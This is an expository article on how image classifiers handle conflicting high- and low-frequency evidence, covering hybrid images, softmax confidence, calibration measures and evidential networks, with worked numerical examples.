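# Conflicting high-frequency and low-frequency evidence in image classifiers and the confident wrong answers it produces

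## Spatial frequency, conflicting evidence and what counts as a confident wrong answer

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "tiger" or "teapot", and gives that class a score between 0 and 1, which users commonly read as the classifier's certainty. Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on labelled photographs. In an ordinary photograph, the coarse layout and the fine detail come from the same object and point to the same class. An experimenter can make a picture in which they point to different classes, for example by laying the fine lines of one animal's face over a blurred image of another's. Classifiers often assign such pictures a single class with high confidence, sometimes one that people do not see in them.

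These pictures are useful because ordinary photographs rarely reveal which kind of evidence a network relies on. They also test the network's confidence score, since a score that stays high when the evidence conflicts is a poor guide to when to trust the answer.

### Splitting an image at a cutoff

Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness changes across an image. Brightness changes slowly across a clear sky, which has low frequencies, and every few pixels across fur, which has high ones. The Fourier transform separates the two. Fleet and Jepson (2005), in *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, describe it as a decomposition into a weighted sum of sinusoids. In two dimensions, each sinusoid is a pattern of soft parallel stripes that covers the whole picture. The MIT lecture *2D Fourier Transforms 1* derives the stripes by showing from the formula that each pattern's brightness stays constant along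 straight lines. The textbook page *Fourier transform* builds a toy image from only three such patterns, though a photograph needs far more.

For a grey image of M × N pixels, with brightness f(m, n) at row m and column n, the transform is

$$F(u,v)=\sum_{\text{all }m,\,n} e^{-2\pi j\,(um/M\,+\,vn/N)}\; f(m,n)$$

The sum runs over every pixel. u and v are the numbers of full cycles of a stripe pattern that fit down and across the image, and j is the square root of −1. Each F(u, v) is a complex number whose size gives the strength of that pattern in the image and whose angle gives the position of the stripes.

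In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split an image into low-frequency and high-frequency components. They arrange the numbers F(u, v) with those for the slowest patterns at the centre, and choose a cutoff radius r. To get the low-frequency component, they keep every number within distance r of the centre, set the rest to zero and transform back. To get the high-frequency component, they do the same but keep only the numbers outside the circle. For a colour image, they repeat this for each channel. The two components add up to the original image.

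Instead of a hard circle, Geng, Park and Owens (2024) use a Gaussian blur in *Factorized Diffusion*. The blurred image is the low component, and whatever the blur removes is the high component. A weaker blur keeps more detail, so it corresponds to a higher cutoff. Because a Gaussian filter's transition is gradual, the cutoff has to be defined by convention, usually as the frequency at which the filter passes half the amplitude.

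"Low" and "high" therefore have no fixed meaning across studies. Wang and colleagues used r = 12 on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels wide. Such an image can hold at most 16 cycles of stripes across its width, so their "low" component retains most of what a person can see. *Hybrid images*, the 2006 paper discussed below, illustrates a cutoff of 16 cycles per image, which obviously blurs its larger pictures but would leave a CIFAR-10 image almost intact. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) calls the two bands "ill-defined" and averages results over cutoffs of 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent. Averaging makes a result depend less on one arbitrary cutoff, but it can hide a preference that reverses partway along the range.

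### Hybrid images

A hybrid image takes its coarse half from one picture and its fine half from another. With LP for the filter that keeps low frequencies and HP for the one that keeps high frequencies, the hybrid of pictures A and B is

$$H = \mathrm{LP}(A) + \mathrm{HP}(B)$$

*Hybrid images* (Oliva, Torralba and Schyns, 2006) describes this construction, which builds on earlier perception experiments by Schyns and Oliva. In practice, the two filters should have different cutoffs that leave a gap between the bands. The gap gives a cleaner switch from one reading to the other, whereas overlapping bands make the picture look muddled at close range.

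One of their examples combines a cheetah's face in the low frequencies with a tiger's face in the high frequencies, with the eyes, mouths and head poses lined up. A viewer at reading distance sees a tiger, because its sharp edges dominate and the soft patches that make up the cheetah look like shading. A few metres away, the viewer sees a cheetah, because the picture covers a smaller angle in the eye and the tiger's finest stripes become too small to resolve. An ordinary overlay of two semi-transparent photographs does not separate with distance in this way, because both pictures are present at every frequency.

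Viewing time has a similar effect. Oliva and colleagues describe experiments in which people who saw a hybrid for 30 milliseconds reported the low-frequency picture, while those who saw it for 150 milliseconds reported the high-frequency one first. They did not notice that the image contained a second picture.

What people see in a hybrid image also depends on the task. Rotshtein, Schofield and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of spatial frequency bands on perceptual decision*, told participants about both halves and asked them to judge one and ignore the other. Participants found it easier to tell houses from flowers using the high band, and flowers from faces using the low band. The band they were trying to ignore still interfered with their answers. So there is no general rule in human vision that one half of a hybrid is the real content and the other half is noise, and a study that compares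 a network with "what people see" has to specify the viewing distance, the exposure time and the question.

Hybrids also differ statistically from natural photographs, in which edges at neighboring scales tend to line up. Oliva and colleagues measured these correlations and found that a hybrid breaks them into two separate groups, one for each source picture. A classifier's mistake on a hybrid may therefore come from the conflict between the two source pictures, or from the image being unlike anything in its training data.

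### Frequency, shape and extent

Writers often use low frequency, shape and global layout interchangeably, and do the same with high frequency, texture and local detail. *Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data* (2020), for instance, places shapes at the lower end of the frequency spectrum and textures at the higher end. This describes many photographs reasonably well, but it does not work as a definition.

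A sharp outline contains high frequencies. If a row of pixels jumps back and forth between black and white, its Fourier sum is, up to a scale factor, the infinite series sin x + (sin 3x)/3 + (sin 5x)/5 + .... The first term alone gives a smooth wave, and the later, higher-frequency terms make the jumps abrupt. Imperial College London's *The 2D Fourier Transform* notes that the artificial jump where the two ends of an image line meet also puts high-frequency components into the spectrum. Rotshtein and colleagues accordingly described the high band to their participants as the image that "looks like a line drawing", and a line drawing of a house, for example, is nearly all shape.

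Texture can be coarse. Five or six broad awning stripes across the whole picture form a repeating surface pattern whose strongest component has a low frequency, and they survive a blur that erases the awning's fringe. Oliva and colleagues reversed the usual pairing of shape with low frequencies and texture with high ones in a hybrid privacy font, which has legible letters in the high band and a masking, text-like texture in the low band. People also do not seem to rely on the lowest frequencies to recognise shape. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) cites masking experiments in which people used the same narrow band of frequencies to recognise letters, faces and unfamiliar shapes.

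A test that pits one object's shape against another's texture therefore does not measure a preference for low over high frequencies. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* tests the two separately, using one set of images for shape against texture and another, filtered at the cutoffs above, for frequency.

"Global" and "local" describe how much of the picture a viewer must take in to get the reading. Frequency alone does not determine this, because every Fourier pattern, high-frequency or low-frequency, spans the entire image. Oliva and colleagues contrast hybrids with photographic mosaics, which are large portraits assembled from small snapshots. A mosaic has a local reading in each tile and a global one in the whole. A hybrid has two global readings, since the tiger's face and the cheetah's both fill the frame.

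Borji (2022), in *CNNs and Transformers Perceive Hybrid Images Similar to Humans*, moves from the distinction between low and high frequencies to the one between global and local structure. He counted which half of a hybrid several networks named at different cutoffs, and concluded that such networks analyse global structure first and local details afterwards. Counts of final answers do not show the order of processing or how large a patch the network used.

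### Logits, confidence and calibration

A classifier computes one raw score for each class, the logit. The softmax function turns K logits z₁ … z_K into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i}}$$

Suppose the logits are 4 for tiger, 2 for cheetah and 0 for teapot. The probabilities are then about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The classifier's answer is "tiger", and its confidence is the largest of the three probabilities, 0.87.

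Calibration asks whether such numbers match the facts. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions, each at a confidence of 0.8: if the classifier is well calibrated, 80 of them should be right. To measure departures from this, researchers sort n predictions into bins B₁ … B_M by confidence and average the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the size of each bin. The result is the expected calibration error:

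$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Guo and colleagues (2017) found that the deep networks of their day were overconfident. A 110-layer network was more accurate than a small, older design, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) later found that some newer families were both accurate and well calibrated, and *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that ConvNeXt, a more recent design, tends to be underconfident, even on heavily altered images. Overconfidence depends on the network and the data, so the 2017 result cannot by itself explain what happens on images with conflicting evidence.

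Calibration also doesn't measure whether the answer for any single image is right. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) points out that a predictor that ignores the image and always outputs the overall class frequencies has an expected calibration error of zero. With ten equally common classes, it would answer with a confidence of 0.1 every time and be right a tenth of the time. A perfectly calibrated classifier that answers with a confidence of 0.99 on each of ten thousand images still gets about a hundred of them wrong.

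### Three meanings of "confident wrong answer"

Sometimes "confident wrong answer" means an answer that contradicts what people see. Wang and colleagues show eight CIFAR-10 images for which a network correctly classified both the original and a high-frequency component that people can barely make out. The network misclassified the low-frequency component, which looks almost the same as the original to a person. They selected the eight images to show that this can happen, not how often it does. What people see in pictures like these is clear enough, but in a hybrid image it depends on viewing distance, so the answer "tiger" can match what someone sees at a desk and contradict what someone sees from across the room.

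When the experimenter knows what went into the picture, a stricter definition applies. An answer is wrong if it names a class that neither source contains, such as "teapot" for the tiger and cheetah. Such an answer is wrong at any viewing distance. Summary measures that compare only two kinds of answer leave these errors out. Shape bias, for example, is the share of shape answers among those that match either the shape or the texture. For hybrids, the corresponding low-frequency bias is the share of low-frequency answers among those that match either half. (*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* uses "low-frequency bias" to mean average performance on images filtered to keep only their low frequencies.) Suppose a network classifies 1,000 hybrids and names the low-frequency class 60 times, the high-frequency class 40 times and some third class 900 times. Its low-frequency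 bias is 0.6, the same as if it had never named a third class and had split its answers 600 to 400. Borji's curves likewise count only answers that name one of the two source fruits.

The third meaning is statistical and refers to confidence that exceeds accuracy over a whole set of images. It differs from the other two because a well-calibrated classifier can still make individual confident mistakes. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) therefore calibrated its classifiers before searching for confident errors, so that the errors it found would not simply result from general overconfidence.

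This statistical meaning is ambiguous when a picture has two defensible labels, because accuracy then depends on which label the experimenter counts as correct. Suppose a classifier answers every hybrid with a confidence of 0.9, naming the low-frequency class on 60 per cent of them, the high-frequency class on 30 per cent and a third class on 10 per cent. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.3 if only the low-frequency label counts as correct, and by 0.6 if only the high-frequency label does. If either label counts, the classifier is perfectly calibrated.

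Taking a vote among human viewers does not remove the difficulty. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) considers an ideal predictor whose probabilities equal the exact shares of human votes. Its top answer always matches the majority label, but its confidence is below 1 wherever people disagree, so it counts as badly calibrated on the standard measure. On sentence pairs chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, the ideal predictor had a calibration error of 0.25, while an ordinary trained language model had a lower error of 0.14.

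Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show that temperature scaling, a standard method for correcting a classifier's confidence, can make calibration worse when labels are ambiguous. The method divides all logits by one number, chosen to make confidence fit the labels on a held-out set. In a toy problem, one of three clusters of points had labels split 70 to 30 between two classes, and the majority vote gave the whole cluster a single label. Scaling reduced the calibration error against the voted labels from 3.25 to 1.11 per cent, but increased it from 6.26 to 9.64 per cent against labels drawn in the true proportions.

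The problem also appears with real photographs. Tao and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, left one network with an error of 4.29 per cent against individual people's labels when it was fitted to majority votes. Fitting it to the full distribution of votes instead left an error of 1.51 per cent. However, the disagreement in CIFAR-10H comes largely from tiny, unclear pictures that were not designed to support two readings.

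Baan and colleagues propose comparing the classifier's probabilities with the vote shares on each item, using half the sum of the absolute differences. A hybrid image would still need a fixed viewing distance. Suppose 90% of viewers see the tiger and 10% see the cheetah from the desk, and these shares reverse from across the room. A classifier that gives 0.9 to tiger and 0.1 to cheetah then has an error of 0 against the desk votes and 0.8 against the votes from across the room.

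## How a classifier can be certain when its evidence disagrees

A classifier's confidence depends on the gaps between its logits, so it can be high even when substantial evidence supports another class. When high-frequency and low-frequency evidence conflict, the size of the gap depends on how much weight the network gives to each, and ordinary training photographs can leave that weighting almost entirely undetermined.

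### Softmax keeps only the differences

Adding the same number to every logit multiplies every term in the softmax fraction by the same factor, which cancels. With two classes, tiger and cheetah, the probability of tiger reduces to

$$p_{\text{tiger}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{tiger}}-z_{\text{cheetah}})}}$$

An image with strong evidence for both tiger and cheetah might have logits of 12 for tiger and 8 for cheetah. The difference of 4 gives a confidence of 0.98. An image with a little evidence for tiger and none for cheetah might have logits of 4 and 0, which also give 0.98. A user who sees only the confidence score cannot distinguish the two cases.

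The other classes provide only a weak reference point. If the logit for teapot is 0 in both cases, the confidence is 0.982 for the image with strong evidence on both sides and 0.965 for the other image. The score separates the two cases well only when the leading classes are nearly tied. For example, logits of 12, 12 and 0 give the first two classes probabilities of about 1/2 each, while logits of 0, 0 and 0 give all three classes a probability of 1/3.

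*ETran* (2023) writes the same relation in logarithms:

$$\log p_{\max} = z_{\max} - \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i}$$

The last term, including its minus sign, is called the energy. It is lower when the logits are larger. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) compares a familiar image with one from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs that the network had not trained on. The confidences were 1.0 and 0.99, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. By the formula above, the top logits must have been about 11.2 and 7.1, a clear difference that barely shows in the softmax confidences.

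Energy is therefore useful for spotting unfamiliar images, but it barely changes when the evidence conflicts. Logits of 12 and 0 have an energy of −12.00, and logits of 12 and 8 have an energy of −12.02. Training also does not directly fix the overall level of the logits, since the usual loss depends only on the probabilities.

### Cues that always agree leave their weights open

The numbers in this example are an illustration and do not come from a trained network. A classifier separates tigers from cheetahs using one coarse cue and one fine cue. Let c be +1 when the coarse cue points to tiger and −1 when it points to cheetah, and let f do the same for the fine cue. The gap between the two logits is a weighted sum:

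$$z_{\text{tiger}} - z_{\text{cheetah}} = w_c\,c + w_f\,f$$

The two cues agree in every training photograph, so the gap is always plus or minus (w_c + w_f). The training data therefore contain information only about the sum of the weights, not how it is divided between them. But on a hybrid with a cheetah in the low frequencies and a tiger in the high ones, the gap is w_f − w_c, which depends on that division.

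| Weight on coarse cue | Weight on fine cue | Confidence when the cues agree | Answer when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 99.995% | Fine cue's class, 98% |
| 5 | 5 | 99.995% | Tie, 50% |
| 7 | 3 | 99.995% | Coarse cue's class, 98% |
| 6 | 14 | over 99.9999% | Fine cue's class, 99.97% |

The networks in the top three rows have the same training loss, accuracy and calibration on ordinary photographs. Testing on ordinary photographs cannot distinguish them, however large the test set. But on the hybrid, two of them give opposite answers, each with 98% confidence.

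The bottom row is the 3/7 network after further training has doubled both weights. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, keeps falling as the sum of the weights grows and never quite reaches zero, so training has a reason to keep raising it. The network has learned nothing new about which cue to trust, but its confidence on the conflict has risen from 98% to 99.97%. The same happens to a nearly even split. With 45% of the weight on the coarse cue, confidence in the fine cue's class is 73% when the weights sum to 10, 88% when they sum to 20 and 98% when they sum to 40. Only an exactly equal split stays at 50%. (Near-binary confidence also turns up in vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text; a later section covers it.)

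Temperature scaling does not help here. If the high-frequency and low-frequency cues agree in every held-out image and the network classifies all of the images correctly, the best-fitting temperature makes the network even more confident.

Real training is less extreme because photographs sometimes lack one of the cues. For instance, blur can remove the fine cue, which leaves the 3/7 network with a gap of only 3. The network is then 95% confident, and its loss is about a thousand times its loss on an ordinary photograph. A modest number of such photographs would increase the coarse weight. How much a real dataset determines the split between the coarse and fine weights therefore depends on how often its photographs contain one cue without the other.

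### What settles the division in practice

When the training data don't determine how the gap is divided between the two cues, the division depends on the training procedure. Gradient descent, the standard procedure, changes each weight in proportion to the strength of its cue. If both weights in the same illustration start at zero, and the fine cue has a strength of 1.5 and the coarse cue a strength of 1, the fine weight grows 1.5 times as fast. Each cue's contribution to the gap is its weight times its strength, so the fine cue contributes 2.25 times as much. When the contributions add up to 10, they are about 6.9 and 3.1, close to the 7/3 division in the table. When the cues conflict, the classifier therefore gives 98% to the class the fine cue supports, even though the two cues are equally reliable and differ only moderately in how easily the network picks them up.

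Deep networks do develop such preferences. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. In some training sets they paired two of these features perfectly (every triangle was red, for example), so either feature was enough to identify the class. They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, then tested how well a linear classifier could read each feature from the networks' upper layers.

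One feature of the pair was always much easier to read than the other. Colour was easier to read than shape, and shape was easier to read than texture, the same order as before training. In some layers of AlexNet, the less readable feature became harder to read than it had been in the untrained network, even though it predicted the label perfectly. In a separate experiment with strings of binary digits, Hermann and Lampinen also found that an easy but less reliable feature sometimes suppressed a harder, more reliable one.

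These experiments measured what the inner layers contain, but not how confident the networks were when shape and colour disagreed. The features were not frequency bands, and the ranking of shape over texture is specific to these artificial images.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues trained networks with several cues that were equally useful for the task. The networks showed a similar preference, favouring simple cues such as colour. Their explanation is that many more settings of a network's weights implement a rule based on a simple cue than one based on a complex cue, so training is more likely to find a simple rule.

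*Gradient Starvation* (2020) explains why the losing cue may never catch up. Once a network classifies an image correctly from a quickly learned feature, that image contributes little further training signal, and the remaining features go unlearned. In the two-cue illustration, the signal from each image is proportional to 1 minus the probability of the right class. That difference starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.0009, a more than 500-fold drop, once the fine cue alone contributes 7.

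The paper demonstrates this with two classes of points in a plane. When the points were shifted slightly so that the horizontal axis alone could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units used that axis and ignored the other. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not change this.

An experiment with photographs comes closer to a conflict between coarse and fine evidence. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the researchers brightened every picture of a dog and darkened every picture of a cat, trained a network on the result, and tested it on unmodified pictures. They concluded that the network used only brightness. Overall brightness is an image's lowest-frequency component, so a very coarse cue displaced all the detail of the animals. But the researchers had made that cue perfectly reliable and very easy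 to detect, so the experiment doesn't show which cue a network would rely on in ordinary training.

### Whether evidence adds up

The two-cue example assumes that each cue adds a fixed amount to the logits, whatever else is in the image. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a family of networks, the BagNets, for which a version of this assumption holds by design. BagNets classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection commonly used with 1,000 classes. A BagNet computes a score for every class from each small square patch of a photograph separately. It averages these scores over all patches to get the logits, then applies softmax. A patch's position in the photograph does not affect the logits.

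A BagNet using patches of 33 × 33 pixels, from photographs 224 pixels wide, included the correct class in its top five answers 87.6% of the time. With 17 × 17 patches, it did so 80.5% of the time, about the same as AlexNet. Adding up small, separate pieces of evidence is therefore enough to do quite well on ImageNet.

A BagNet also makes understandable mistakes. Brendel and Bethge show a photograph of a cleaver that their network labelled "granny smith", a kind of apple, because the edges of green cucumber pieces look like those of apples. The averaging step does not check whether the pieces of an image belong together. They point out that five unconnected wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

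Additivity makes a testable prediction. Let ℓ(x) be the logit of a class for image x, and let δ₁, δ₂, ... be changes to separate parts of the image. For a BagNet with patches q pixels wide, and changes more than q pixels apart,

$$\ell(x)-\ell\Bigl(x+\sum_i \delta_i\Bigr)=\sum_i\bigl[\ell(x)-\ell(x+\delta_i)\bigr]$$

Making all the changes together has the same effect as adding up the effects of making them one at a time. Brendel and Bethge tested how closely this holds in ordinary deep networks. They divided each image into a grid and replaced about a quarter of the squares with their average colour, first one at a time and then all at once. They then computed the correlation between the summed effects of the single replacements and the effect of the combined replacement.

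In VGG-16, an older and relatively simple network, parts of the image more than 30 pixels apart interacted little. Interactions were stronger in deeper, more accurate networks such as ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169, where the contribution of one part depends more on the rest of the image. The test is somewhat lenient because it measures correlation, which would be perfect even if the joint effect were always half the sum of the separate effects.

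A second test of VGG-16 supports the same conclusion. It used photographs scrambled by a texture-synthesis method that keeps local patterns but destroys the overall arrangement. People found these images much harder to recognise than the originals, while VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. The method does not work for ResNets and DenseNets, so there is no comparable figure for the deeper networks.

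Both tests concern different places in an image, whereas the two halves of a hybrid occupy the same place. Every patch of a hybrid contains some of each half, and a BagNet passes the patch through many nonlinear layers before adding anything, so even a network that is perfectly additive across patches may combine the two frequency bands non-additively. Measurements of the logits of summed images, described in the section on adversarial perturbations, address this more directly. A BagNet is also poorly suited to detecting the coarsest layout, because in a photograph 224 pixels wide, a pattern with fewer than about seven cycles across the image does not complete one cycle within a 33-pixel patch.

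A single unit shows where non-additivity comes from. Suppose a unit outputs zero until its input exceeds 1, and outputs the excess after that. If the coarse and fine halves of a hybrid each supply an input of 0.8, each half alone produces nothing, but together they produce 0.6. The unit has detected a feature that neither half contains by itself, and that feature might belong to a class that is in neither source picture.

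Additive evidence can also favor a third class, because a class with moderate support from both halves can outscore two classes that each have strong support from only one. Suppose the coarse half contributes 6 to the cheetah logit and 4 to the leopard logit, and the fine half contributes 6 to tiger and 4 to leopard. The totals are 6 for cheetah, 6 for tiger and 8 for leopard, so the classifier predicts leopard with a confidence of 0.79, or 0.96 if training doubles all the weights. A confident answer that matches neither source therefore doesn't prove that the network combined the bands in a complicated way.

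### Vacuity and dissonance

Some networks report separately how much evidence they have and how far it conflicts. As Hu, Ou and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks*, describe, an evidential network replaces the softmax layer with one whose outputs are never negative. The outputs e₁ … e_K count as amounts of evidence for the K classes. The network's belief in class k, b_k, and its vacuity, u, are

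$$b_k=\frac{e_k}{S},\qquad u=\frac{K}{S},\qquad S=K+\sum_{i=1}^{K}e_i$$

The beliefs and the vacuity add up to 1. Vacuity is 1 when there is no evidence and shrinks as evidence for any class comes in. The probability of class k is (e_k + 1)/S, which is the belief in that class plus an equal share of the vacuity.

Dissonance measures conflict among the beliefs. It relies on a balance term, which is 1 when two beliefs are equal and 0 when one of them is zero:

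$$\mathrm{Bal}(b_i,b_j)=1-\frac{|b_i-b_j|}{b_i+b_j},\qquad
\mathrm{Diss}=\sum_{i=1}^{K} b_i\,\frac{\sum_{j\neq i} b_j\,\mathrm{Bal}(b_i,b_j)}{\sum_{j\neq i} b_j}$$

Suppose a network with 10 classes finds evidence of 50 for tiger, 40 for cheetah and none for anything else. S is 50 + 40 + 10 = 100, so the beliefs are 0.5 and 0.4 and the vacuity is 0.1. The balance is 1 − 0.1/0.9, or 0.89, and the dissonance is (0.5 + 0.4) × 0.89 = 0.8. The top probability is 51/100, or 0.51. The vacuity is low because the network has plenty of evidence, and the dissonance is high because most of that evidence conflicts.

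When only two classes have any evidence, the dissonance formula simplifies to twice the smaller belief. The measure therefore depends on how much evidence for the losing class is left at the output:

| Evidence for tiger, cheetah | Vacuity | Dissonance | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 40 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 5, 4 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| 50, 5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| 50, 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.85 |

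The evidence of 5 and 4 is both scarce and conflicting. Zhao, Ou and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Classification Uncertainty using Regularized Evidential Neural Networks*, note that uncertainty from scarce evidence (vacuity) and uncertainty from conflicting evidence (dissonance) can occur together. But Zhao (2022), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, proves that the two never add up to more than 1.

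Entropy, a common measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, cannot distinguish conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence. Hu and colleagues compare a three-class network that has a large and equal amount of evidence for every class with one that has no evidence for any. Both give each class a probability of one third, so they have the same entropy. Vacuity, which measures the lack of evidence, is close to 0 for the first network and exactly 1 for the second.

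The bottom row of the table shows the main weakness of dissonance for detecting frequency conflicts. The image may contain a clear cheetah in its low frequencies, but if earlier layers have discarded that coarse cue, no cheetah evidence reaches the output and the dissonance is 0, the same as for an ordinary photograph of a tiger. Hermann and Lampinen's losing features show that training can suppress even a perfectly informative cue inside a network. *Flexible Visual Recognition by Evidential Modeling of Confusion and Ignorance* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains that standard evidential training penalizes evidence for every class except the labelled one. This may worsen the problem, because on ordinary photographs, where the cues agree, the penalty trains the network to output evidence for a single class.

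Zhao and colleagues (2019) tried to train a network to report conflict by adding a reward for high dissonance on selected CIFAR-10 images. For each training image, they found the ten most similar images by comparing raw pixels and measured how much the labels disagreed. They then selected the 500 images with the most disagreement. This trains the network to report conflict where images of different classes look alike as a whole, but it does not supply images whose coarse and fine parts point to different classes.

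Fan and colleagues changed the network's output so that each class gets its own plausibility between 0 and 1, and the plausibilities need not add up to 1. The belief in one class alone is its plausibility multiplied by 1 minus the plausibility of each other class. If tiger and cheetah both have a plausibility of 0.9 and all other classes have 0, then tiger alone gets 0.09, cheetah alone gets 0.09, and 0.81 goes to "confusion" between the two. The remaining 0.01 is "ignorance". Because a high plausibility for tiger does not force cheetah's down, the output can represent strong evidence for both.

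They tested whether a high confusion score between the predicted class and another class indicated that the other class was correct, using images that their networks had misclassified. They used a ranking measure on which guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100. On CIFAR-10, their method scored 89.5, against 63.4 for softmax and 60.4 for a standard evidential network. On a version of ImageNet shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, it scored 97.6, against 58.2 for softmax and 58.3 for the evidential network. Classification accuracy was nearly the same for all three.

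When a network makes an ordinary mistake, it can still retain evidence for the right class that its usual outputs do not reveal. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because softmax and standard evidential networks have no confusion score, so the researchers had to use the difference between class scores instead. The misclassified images also had no planted conflicts.

### Maps of missing and conflicting evidence

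In *Visualizing Uncertainty*, Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) turn vacuity and dissonance into heatmaps that show where in an image each arises. They start with an evidential network's beliefs about the whole image, then compute an attribution map for each class, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to that class's score. They use FullGrad, which accounts for the network's internal bias terms as well as the pixels. Simpler maps based on logit gradients can change even when the predictions don't, because adding the same function of the image to every logit can change the gradients but not the softmax probabilities.

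The vacuity map is 1 minus the sum of the attribution maps, each weighted by the belief in its class. It is high where no believed class has much support. The dissonance map compares every pair of classes with beliefs above 0.1 and marks the pixels that matter about equally to both. If fewer than two classes pass the threshold, the whole map is zero. Evidence of 50 and 5 in the table above would give a blank map, because the weaker belief is 0.08.

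Jeong and colleagues applied the method to handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10, larger photographs from ten easy ImageNet classes (Imagenette), and brain scans labelled by severity of dementia. The networks had accuracies of 0.95 to 0.99. For the main evaluation, they also trained the networks to be maximally uncertain about noisy, shuffled, inverted and rotated images.

In one CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat, the network's belief was 0.35 for cat and 0.37 for dog, with a dissonance of 0.70 and a vacuity of 0.28. The dissonance map highlighted the face and upper body. Another image showed the Statue of Liberty and a parachutist. There is no class for statues, and the network divided its belief between parachute (0.47) and church (0.33), with a dissonance of 0.65. The evidence for these two classes came from separate objects, which is difficult for the map because its formula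 gives zero to any pixel that matters to only one of the two classes.

A brain-scan example in the paper contains an error. The reported beliefs are 0.36 for mild dementia and 0.49 for very mild dementia, which leaves at most 0.15 for vacuity, but the reported vacuity is 0.37. That vacuity and the reported dissonance of 0.71 also add up to more than 1, which is impossible by Zhao's theorem.

To check the maps, the team deleted pixels in order of their map scores, starting from the highest in one run and from the lowest in another. If a map is informative, dissonance should fall further when the high-scoring pixels go first. It did, by an average of 0.14 across the five datasets, ranging from 0.02 on the brain scans to 0.23 on Imagenette. The corresponding average for maps of belief was 0.44, so the method locates support for a class much more clearly than conflict.

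These averages provide limited evidence about confident mistakes because the team tested only images that the network had classified correctly. They used up to 200 per class, choosing those with the highest belief, which are the least likely to contain a conflict. Only five of the MNIST images and 33 of the brain scans had any dissonance.

In a smaller test, the team rotated a handwritten 9 in steps from upright to upside down, and the network made more mistakes as the angle grew. Vacuity stayed high throughout, while dissonance peaked early in the rotation and again late, where the shape could be mistaken for more than one digit.

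Jeong and colleagues did not test frequency conflicts. Their images include similar animals, separate objects and rotated digits, but no hybrids and no pictures with a frequency band removed. Their maps also show only where a conflict is. In a hybrid, where both readings cover the same pixels, a map could mark the tiger's face as conflicting without showing that the conflict is between its coarse and fine content. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. Their method computes beliefs in one pass over the whole image and then spreads them across its pixels, so a dog's face or body shown alone might produce quite different beliefs. The equivalent check for a frequency conflict would be to give the network the low-frequency and high-frequency components separately.

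## What removing frequency bands shows

The simplest way to look for a frequency conflict is to give a network the low-frequency and high-frequency components of a picture separately. Researchers have mostly done this with ordinary photographs, in which both components come from the same object. Because these photographs weren't designed to contain a conflict, researchers look for ones whose two components get different labels and compare those labels with the network's label for the whole picture.

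Suppose a network labels a photograph "frog", its high-frequency component "frog" and its low-frequency component "deer". The coarse layout may also favor "deer" in the intact photograph, where the fine detail outweighs it. But the network may also not have been trained on images without fine detail, and may misclassify the low-frequency component for that reason. In that case, the coarse layout could still have supported "frog" in the intact photograph.

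### Detail that people barely see

The eight CIFAR-10 pictures from the first section, which Wang and colleagues split at r = 12, all follow this pattern. They show a frog, a car, a bird, a truck, a cat, an airplane and two ships. ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, labelled every whole picture correctly. At this cutoff, the low-frequency component keeps only about 43 per cent of the Fourier coefficients, but the discarded patterns are so weak that a person hardly notices their absence.

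Haohan Wang, the study's first author, reports about 600 such images in an ML@CMU blog article that AIhub republished in 2020. He does not say how many images the team searched. If the team searched all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the share is about 6 per cent.

Some of the 600 images could fit the pattern by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that the network classifies 9,000 test images correctly, misclassifies the low-frequency components of 3,000 of these, and classifies high-frequency components at random. With ten classes, about 300 images would then fit the pattern. Chance is a less likely explanation if the network's predictions for high-frequency components vary with the picture, as they do in the eight examples, where the correct predictions span seven different classes.

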